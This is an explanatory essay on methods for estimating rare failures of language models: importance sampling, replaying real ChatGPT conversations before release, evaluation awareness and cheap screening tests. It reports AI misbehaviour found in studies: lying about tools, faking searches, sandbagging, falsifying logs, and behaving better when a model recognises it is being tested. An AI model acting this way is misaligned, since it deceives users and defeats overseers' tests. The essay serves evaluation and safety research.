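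A precise risk estimate for one prompt therefore does not reliably predict how the model will respond when a user words the question differently. A developer would have to estimate the risk for many wordings and would still need a way to generalise to the rest.

Steering also requires access to a model's parameters, which developers have but outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't. The experiments covered only small models that answered a single message without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers explain how to extend the formula to reasoning and to whole conversations, though conversations would also require the evaluator to simulate the user. These extensions are mathematically valid, but longer texts would make the formula's weights less stable, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

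### Making the method work for rarer failures

Yang and colleagues point out that building and tuning a steered model also requires examples of the failure, and for a very rare failure there may be none. Their own method trains a copy of the model towards the failure, using a score that can show progress before any failure has occurred. It also penalises the copy for departing from the original, and adjusts the penalty according to how much the weights vary.

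They tested this mainly on a simple event, the appearance of a particular word in a short text. They calculated the word's probability at every step from the model's word probabilities, so they could check probabilities as low as 1 in a billion without seeing the word. In one set of tests on GPT-2 Small, a very small model, the words had probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Including the training of the copy, it was about 950 times more efficient.

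The method saved much less compute on more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, it needed at best one-eleventh as much compute as direct sampling, and for the more common combinations it needed more. Harmful instructions can take many more forms than three words in any order, so the results for single words probably overstate the savings for real harms.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated instead of using the correction formula. They blended a model with a version whose refusals had been disabled and measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased, so they extended the line to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if a half-and-half blend complied 10% of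 the time and a blend with three quarters of the original complied 1% of the time, the line would predict 0.1% for the original.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which requests would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. However, for importance sampling they drew answers from the version without refusals, with none of the tuning that had kept the steered models close to the originals, so the comparison probably makes importance sampling look worse than it is. The result also comes from one small model, and they warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

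### Other ways to estimate rare events

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem for language models in a narrower form. It specified a rule for generating random prompts and estimated how often the model's most probable next word would be a particular rare word. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton searched for prompts that made the word more likely, then used importance sampling to correct for the search. Pernice and Aranguri report that this did better than the other methods Wu and Hilton tried. The correction was possible because Wu and Hilton had written the rule and so knew how likely each prompt was. Nobody has such a rule for real users' prompts, and a single word is rarely harmful by itself.

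Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique that physicists use to study rare events such as phase transitions. A program takes an answer, cuts it off at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours answers with a high score for the property of interest. Repeating these steps creates a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one. In the long run, the chain visits answer x in proportion to

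P(x) × exp(λ s(x))

where s(x) is the score and λ determines how strongly the rule favours high scores. Since the researchers know how strong this preference is, they can run chains with several values of λ and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, would write text that is very hard to read. Its sampling chains reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did with about the same amount of generated text. The paper's plain-language summary describes completions with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion, studied with only 8 million generations. Some of the least readable texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, which few test writers would have thought to look for, and the model assigned these texts a surprisingly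 high probability.

The basic method does not require a model's weights, as long as the evaluator can have the model continue a partly written answer. But it does require a score that changes gradually, so that the program can detect when an answer is getting closer to failure. Readability works well for this, but whether an agent deleted a database is a yes-or-no outcome, and Dorman and colleagues accept that an evaluator would have to construct a smoother proxy for it.

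Direct sampling cannot confirm their rarest estimates either. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to words with known probabilities, it found no examples of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. They suggest it failed because small edits to an answer seldom lead to a very different kind of answer. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

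### Models without open weights

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers. A small open model converts random numbers into prompts, so the researchers can draw from a known distribution. They send 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and keep the 10% with the most severe answers. They then vary those prompts, keeping only variants whose answers meet the same severity cut-off, until they have 1,000 again. Each repetition selects the top tenth of the previous group, so they multiply the probability of an answer that severe by 0.1 each time.

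Most of their tests counted an answer as severe if it reached 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-off for the top 10% was 878 tokens in the first group, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. About a third of the final group reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

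or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, from which direct sampling would have been expected to find only one severe answer. In four other cases, the researchers compared their estimates with larger direct samples and found close agreement. They do not claim to have shown that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

The main weakness is the prompts, which are built from randomly selected word fragments and are unlikely to resemble anything a user would type. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When the researchers used a different small model to create the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. They therefore offer the probabilities for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often failures occur in use. The method is promising for that purpose, although very long answers are a much easier failure to score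 than dangerous advice.

### Automated search for failures

Developers can also have one model search for failures in another without calculating how likely those failures are. The searching model, or auditor, writes a prompt, reads the answer and adjusts its next attempt. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains models to do this and calls them investigator agents. In Anthropic's tool Petri, the auditor receives a short description of what to investigate. It then plays the user, and simulates any software the model under test tries to operate, over many turns of conversation. A grader scores the result. Bloom, a later Anthropic tool, generates many scenarios designed to bring out one chosen behaviour. Eshra and colleagues say it measures how often the behaviour appears in those scenarios and how severe it is.

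Search is better than the estimation methods at discovering failures nobody has defined in advance, because an auditor can pursue an unexpected answer. A single example proves that a failure is possible. But as Eshra and colleagues argue, search methods concentrate on prompts that cause failures, so their results don't show what share of ordinary prompts would cause the same failure.

Importance sampling can correct for a similar distortion because evaluators can compute the probability of every answer under both models. To correct a search in the same way, an evaluator would need to weight each conversation by the chance that it occurs in real use divided by the chance that the auditor produces it, and the first of these is unknown. Suppose a model fails in 30 of 100 audit conversations based on one scenario. The audit result would be the same whether the scenario arises in 1 in 10 million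 real conversations, causing about 30 failures per billion conversations, or in 1 in 1,000, causing about 300,000.

A developer who treats the auditor's success rate as a failure rate will often overestimate the risk, because an auditor can keep changing its approach until something works and can construct situations that real users would almost never create. This matters less if the developer is worried about a determined attacker, who may do the same.

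Search can also make a model look safer than it is. An auditor may overlook the circumstances that cause a failure, or refuse to create them. For example, Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four StrongREJECT requests related to biosecurity, even though the researchers had chosen it because it refused less often than comparable models. The model under test may also detect the audit and behave better than usual. Many search programs collect only one answer to each prompt, so they can easily miss prompts that occasionally cause a failure.

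Bloom's frequencies also come from invented scenarios, so they do not give a failure rate for real use. A developer can still use them to check whether a new version does better than the previous one on the same scenarios.

Search and importance sampling can complement each other. An auditor's search can find a situation in which a model sometimes fails and provide the examples needed to build a steered copy. Importance sampling can then estimate how often the original model fails in that situation, which a search that stops at the first failure cannot do. The developer would still need to know how often real users get into such situations, and records of their conversations are the most direct evidence.

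## The case for replaying real conversations before release

Most of the methods described so far use test prompts written by people or generated by programs. Their results apply to real use only if real users send similar prompts, and usually nobody knows whether they do. Researchers at OpenAI therefore replay real conversations. Before releasing a new model, they have it write the next reply in conversations that people had with an existing model, and they count the bad replies.

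*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why standard tests may poorly predict how models behave in use: they cover too few situations, they overrepresent prompts likely to cause failures, and models can often recognise them as tests. Replaying a random sample of real conversations helps with all three. It also shows how often real users get into a given situation, which a search for failures does not. A situation that arises in 1 in 1,000 conversations will also arise in about 1 in 1,000 replays.

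### How a replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and the researchers draw a random sample of user messages from them. They delete everything after each sampled message, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in a software environment as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.

Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any it finds, write grading instructions for each kind, and then stop changing the instructions. A grader labels every reply, and the share labelled as misbehaviour is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same grader to a sample of real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

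In their notation, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. For a kind of misbehaviour c, the forecast is

rate of c in use with GPT-5.4 ≈ rate of c in 5.4 → 5.2

Each replay stops after one reply, because the real user is not there to answer. When Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns, their estimates did not noticeably improve. But the replay keeps everything the user had said before, so it can reveal some harms that depend on a user's particular circumstances and that single-message prompts miss, such as advising someone to fast when she mentioned much earlier that she takes insulin.

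### What the researchers tested

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied the Thinking version of each, which reasons before it answers. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split roughly equally among the other three.

The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software. The sample may therefore miss some severe harms, since somebody planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat.

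The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used GPT-5 for all the grading. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to work in the background. None of the 20 dealt specifically with biological weapons or computer intrusion.

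They compared their forecasts with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it collects from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This set covers only nine of the categories. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but not all of them were made before release. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved its software and registered new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day. The studies of earlier releases were retrospective.

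### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Across the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller when all 27 cases were counted, including those with little change. Replays got 20 of the 27 right, and the difficult prompts got 16.

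Extremist content accounts for three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so the measured rate stayed at zero while the real rate moved up, down and up again. This is a real example of the clean test run problem described in the first section. But the real rates are also based on very few extremist replies. GPT-5.1's rate was 2 in 100,000, or about four replies in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, replays would have got 9 out of 10 cases right and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10, which is a much less striking difference.

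Replays also give a rate directly. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the average error was a factor of 1.75. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew roughly which were common would get a high correlation too.

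The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
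| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The best argument for replaying real conversations is the forecast for lying about tools. The rate of this behavior more than tripled between the two releases, and the replays predicted the increase almost exactly. A developer who saw that forecast could have worked on the problem before release.

Overall, however, replays did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, mainly because of poor forecasts for invented facts and calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the previous rate a good forecast, while the replay software introduced errors of its own. Replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed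 by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

Replays can still be useful despite this result, because a forecast that reuses the previous rate can't predict any change. But before release a developer doesn't know which categories will change. If a replay forecasts that a rate will fall by half, the fall may be real or may come from the software. For invented facts, the replay forecast a fall by half, but the actual rate rose by a fifth.

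Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Replays gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The team's planned statistical test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.047, meaning that a result this favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. After seeing the real rates, the team found mistakes in the figures for both alternatives. Correcting them made replays look worse and raised the p-value from 0.006. The team published the less favourable figures, which makes the rest of the study easier to believe, and says that nobody should treat the final p-value as confirmation of its prediction.

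### The calculator that looked like a search

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given a much closer forecast of 11.0.

Replays can mispredict the real rate because the conversations are out of date or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations (5.4 → 5.4). These conversations were current, so any gap between this rate and the real rate had to come from the environment. Comparing 5.4 → 5.4 with 5.4 → 5.2, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, isolated the effect of using older conversations.

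The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was software that processed replays differently from real ChatGPT conversations. They have since changed it, but have not yet published forecasts for ChatGPT made with the new version.

Using older conversations caused fewer problems than the team had expected, which suggests that the distribution shift between successive GPT-5 releases was modest. But these were versions of one product, released a few months apart to much the same users.

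What people ask also changes while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from several weeks or months, and conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent ones.

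Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find a new behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But they ran this audit afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that the audit would have missed a new kind only if it occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, it would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assume that the audit catches anything that appears ten times, but calculator hacking alone isn't enough evidence for that. Even if they are right, a misbehaviour just below the limit could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

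### Replays without private data

Only developers have recent records of their users' conversations. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test their forecasts. WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is weak evidence, but it could help an independent evaluator notice a large problem or compare models from different companies. It is unknown whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since the people in it were using ChatGPT.

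Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Some of the graders needed this reasoning, for example because they counted a false statement as an invented fact only if the reasoning indicated that the model took the statement to be false. Without the chain of thought, the average error on dishonesty and similar categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

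### Replaying an agent's work

A conversation consists only of text, so it is easy to replay. An agent that writes software may read hundreds of files, run programs and send requests to other computers, and what it does next depends on the results. By the time a developer replays the task, the files have changed and the other computers may respond differently. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems would be worse, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

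Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes the output that the command would probably have produced. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the second model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could repeat the same result for the same command
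- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of real commands and their outputs
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook simulations made without the aids for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the agent repeated tasks that the same model had originally done, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records.

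These are strong results for a difficult problem, but simulated command output can be plausible and still differ from what the real system would have returned, and that difference may change the agent's next step. The record of the original task also becomes less useful when a new model takes a different route from the old one, which is when a developer would most want a realistic test. The researchers could also use only tasks for which they had the complete code. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks but no comparison with what the model did after release.

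### Failures that replays will miss

A random sample of real conversations contains rare failures only as often as they really occur. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So a replay of this size, larger than any that Williams and colleagues ran for a single release, would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens about 100 times in a billion conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer would need to replay 30 million conversations, the same number that any other random test would need. The developer would still have to separate the few real failures from the grader's false alarms.

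Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it, much as importance sampling does. This would help if the developer can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

Oversampling cannot help with situations that the old conversations don't contain. If a new model is the first that can work unattended for several days, the old conversations will include no such task. People also change what they ask for once they learn what a new model can do. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to a sudden increase in a model's abilities, and such an increase may well bring the most serious new risks.

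Attackers are a further difficulty because the old conversations contain tricks people developed against the old model, and a replay that stops after one reply gives attackers no chance to adjust to the new one.

Replays are therefore most useful for failures that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies and in kinds of conversation that people already have. Many failures worth preventing are this common, and a rate of 10 in 100,000 would produce 100,000 bad replies in a billion. To test for much rarer failures, a developer has to create the dangerous situation deliberately, and the model may then distinguish the test from real use.

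### Whether models can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models can show it in several ways, which researchers measure separately. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2.

The first measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They took this approach from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues.

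For the second, a monitoring model read GPT-5.2's chain of thought and recorded whether GPT-5.2 had written that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. The third covers a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor the model's work when the task contains nothing about this, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
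|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The standard tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The separate copy recognised nearly all of them as tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

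In replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, which is the strongest result in the study. In an extreme case, a model might behave well only when it believed it was being tested, and recognise tests as accurately as the separate copy did. It would then behave well in at least 98.9% of standard test cases but in only about 5% of real conversations. In replays it would take at most about 14% of conversations for tests, so it would misbehave in most of the others and the developer would find out.

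But a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily consider whether it is in one. The separate copy identified at least 98.9% of the alignment tests, while GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in such a test in at most 26.8% of cases. In the other cases, GPT-5.2 may not have considered the question, or it may have recognised the test without writing so, and the chain of thought alone is not enough to tell which.

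The habit can also develop without any training on alignment tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked it in o3, an earlier reasoning model, during a stage of training meant only to improve the model's abilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage. In one scenario, o3 reasoned more about oversight even though its chain of thought got no longer, so the increase there was not just a result of the model writing more overall.

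### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, so a high recognition rate doesn't prove that the test result is wrong. To find out whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, researchers have to vary recognition while keeping the situation the same.

In a 2025 joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, Schoen and colleagues took cases in which a model had reasoned that it was in a test and removed that reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, then became more common. The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on its belief that it was being tested.

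This makes another of the project's results harder to interpret. The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. According to OpenAI, covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the drop may be real, but OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising the tests.

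Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test, so a developer can't assume that recognition always makes a model look safer than it is. In one scenario, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that a high score on a set of questions would stop its release, to see whether it would deliberately answer badly. Between the end of the ability training and the finished model, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

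In another scenario, the model had a strong incentive to falsify a log. Over the same period, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs of unwritten awareness of being tested. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, summarises the results from the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model in April 2026. In about 29% of test sessions, the internal activity indicated that the model took the situation for a test without writing so. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the model became somewhat more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse, and the effect was consistent. This experiment is more informative than a count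 of written remarks because Anthropic changed the awareness directly, although suppressing one kind of activity can have side effects on others.

Counts of written comments about being tested can mislead in a different way. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the same card, hugobowne reports that Anthropic attributes the difference more to an increase in refusals and a change in their wording than to a change in how the model reasons about tests.

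Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by using only test runs in which the model never mentions a test. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits this way, but it says this is far from a full solution, and the 29% figure shows why.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic found that in three of its own security tests, Claude treated real computers on the internet as part of an exercise because the instructions had wrongly described the whole environment as a simulation.

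### How much a good result is still worth

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026). This would make tests of behaviour weaker evidence of alignment. It could also affect tests of dangerous abilities, because a model might deliberately do badly to get released or be monitored less.

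Anthropic nevertheless concludes that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessments. It is making its tests more realistic by building scenarios from records of real work inside the company. It also intends to keep some safety arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release. As Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it cited recent security incidents as the reason.

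In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the word "partially", arguing that awareness could undermine the assessments considerably, and much more so if a model is dangerously misaligned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that if models often notice an audit and can hide their aims when they do, an audit should not be expected to catch a model that consistently pursues bad aims.

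Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 new models has dangerous hidden aims. Harmless models pass an alignment test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 20% of the time if they do not recognise the test. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass 95% of the time too, a pass leaves the probability at 1%. The test would still measure ordinary faults in harmless models accurately, so it could have a good record but be worthless for detecting the danger that worries Mowshowitz.

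How far this applies to current models is uncertain. The experiments with o3 and Mythos Preview show that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, but not that either model was hiding a coherent plan. Anthropic's qualifier "partially" seems reasonable for faults that a model doesn't try to hide. For deliberate concealment, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because Anthropic cannot show that its methods detect all such awareness.

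More realistic tests would reduce the disagreement, and UK AISI has tried to build some. When it ran real tasks through its test software, models could not reliably tell them from the original records. They could still recognise, to some extent, the scenarios that the software generated to test safety. The institute found no research sabotage by three Claude models in such scenarios, but it notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A sabotage test has to include an opportunity for sabotage, and an unusually good opportunity may make a model more likely to recognise the test.

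## The case for cheap tests as a first screen

A realistic sabotage test or a large replay takes far more work than a list of prompts, so a developer can't run every such study on every version of a model. A cheap test can help decide which versions need one. To do this, it only has to pick out the versions that might be dangerous, not predict how often a harm will occur. The developer can then study those versions properly and spend less effort on the rest.

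The expensive alternative to a cheap test is often a human uplift study. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that such studies should become the main measure of AI safety. Each one requires volunteers, a realistic task and a comparison group without the model, so few developers could repeat it for every minor update.

### The logic of a screen

Suppose the dangerous task is to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and the easy version is to answer written questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. A model that can guide the person should also be able to answer the questions. If it fails them, the developer can presume that it cannot do the dangerous task and clear it of that risk. Passing does not show that the model is dangerous, because guiding a beginner takes many other abilities.

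Epoch AI, a research institute, reached a similar conclusion about real tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, it finds that existing biology tests do not provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs develop weapons. The tests arguably leave out the physical difficulties of laboratory work, and Epoch AI thinks uplift studies with real laboratory tasks would probably be needed to settle the question. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in introducing stricter safeguards because of such tests. The two positions are consistent if the tests serve as a screen, because the results had shown that the danger was plausible and could no longer rule it out.

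The presumption fails if the model can do the dangerous task but not the easy one. For example, a biology student might correct a model's mistakes about procedures and need its help only with planning. The model would fail the written questions but still be dangerous if that student used it.

It also fails if the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on the test. A model might choose to do this or, as Kumari reports, do it because a person told it to. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a grader look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will stay true of more capable models. That worry is reasonable, because a model that hid its abilities well would also have a motive to hide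 its reasoning. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify assumptions like these when they use test results to claim that a model is safe.

Even with these assumptions, the reasoning applies only to abilities. Refusing a crude request for a bomb recipe is not a step towards refusing a clever one, so a model can pass 500 easy refusal tests and still give a skilled attacker the recipe. Researchers have to test separately and empirically whether a model's mild misconduct predicts severe misconduct.

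### Where to set the threshold

The developer has to choose the score above which a model gets the expensive study. Suppose it will test 100 model versions over several years, 10 of which could do the dangerous task. On an easy test marked out of 100, the dangerous models score 70 on average and the harmless ones 40. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. These numbers are invented, but whenever the two groups' scores overlap, the developer faces the same kind of trade-off between missing dangerous models and studying harmless ones.

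| Score above which a model gets the study | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models studied, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 2 |
| 55 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 82 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 55 adds fewer than four needless studies for each additional dangerous model caught, while lowering it from 55 to 40 adds about 23.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous, C the cost of a study, and L the loss if the developer releases a dangerous model without one. If the study always detects the danger, it is worth running when

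q × L > C, or q > C/L

If missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as doing a study, the developer should study every model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. In the example, this lowers the threshold to about 20, and 82 of the 90 harmless models get a study they don't need. A screen saves fewer studies when the harm is worse, and more when dangerous models are rarer. With 1 dangerous model in 100, the best threshold would be about 38, and the screen would spare 44% of the harmless models.

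Testers should also allow for scores that understate a model's ability. If poor prompting took 15 points off every score, a threshold of 55 would miss half of the dangerous models instead of 16%. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer for this reason. A buffer can also give the developer months of warning before a model reaches the real danger level, and allow for better prompting techniques discovered after the test.

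### How developers and regulators use screens

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, follows this pattern. According to the newspaper Business Standard, it combines automated evaluations with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI sets indicator thresholds for the automated tests in advance. A model that scores above a threshold may have reached a dangerous level of ability, and the deeper assessments check whether it has.

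Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the test results, monitoring and any incidents, the developer has to broaden or deepen its assessment or carry out a full one.

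Anthropic's policy once included an almost pure example of a screen. A model that passed a "red-line" test needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic also had "yellow-line" tests, which were easier to run, and designed them so that a model that failed them would also fail the red-line tests. If a model passed the yellow-line tests, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had strengthened its safeguards or run new tests.

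Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied more on written argument since its 2026 rewrite. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats it considers, its evidence and its safeguards, and maintains a roadmap of planned safety work. The result of a cheap test is now one piece of evidence in this argument and no longer triggers a fixed response. Mowshowitz reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time.

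Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A screen gives less assurance if a developer can move the threshold after seeing the score. Revising a threshold can be sensible if the old one was badly chosen, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether that was the reason.

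Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. A team with this access could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though this would be much easier with a threshold fixed in advance.

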